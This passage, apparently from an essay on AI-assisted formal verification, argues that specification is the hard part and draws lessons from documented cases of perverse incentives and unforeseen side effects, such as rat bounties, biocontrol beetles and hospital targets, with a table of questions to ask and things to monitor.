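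Ammann and Dickson now agree that much of the difficulty lies in specification. In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help more with proving theorems than with modelling and specification. Ammann writes that, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, unusual situations and counterexamples.

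### A list of things people forgot

The catalogues can help with that search, because many of their entries describe an assumption that failed. Nobody needs a base rate to use them this way, and even an apocryphal story can suggest a useful question. Probably nobody farmed cobras in Delhi, but the cobra story is still a good reason to ask whether people could produce more of whatever a plan pays for.

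| Case | Question to ask about a new plan | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi's rat bounty | Can people produce more of what the plan pays for? | Living rats as well as tails |
| Fort Benning's pig bounty | Does the plan also help the thing it is meant to reduce? | Pigs and their food, in areas with and without the bounty |
| Thistle weevil | Whose losses would not count as a reason to reject the plan? | Seeds of native thistles |
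| Leaf beetle released against parthenium | What is present in the field but missing from the test? | Sunflowers growing near parthenium |
| New Zealand's hospital target | Can staff meet the measure without achieving its purpose? | Where patients are when the clock stops |
| Irrigation schemes | What else will thrive on what the plan supplies? | Infections in villages near the canal |

Asking these questions takes time, and a model that included every suggestion might be impossible to verify. To find out which questions are worth asking, researchers could write a checklist from half of the documented cases and count how many of the omitted variables in the other half it would have caught. They should also try it on interventions that did no harm, since a checklist that flagged every plan would be useless.

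Biologists have learned from past cases in roughly this way. After insects damaged native thistles, biologists began to test native plants too, and a much smaller share of later attacks were on untested plants. But the broom seed beetle's attack on tree lucerne still took twelve years to discover, so whoever monitors a new canal should keep counting infections long after the harvest has reached its target.
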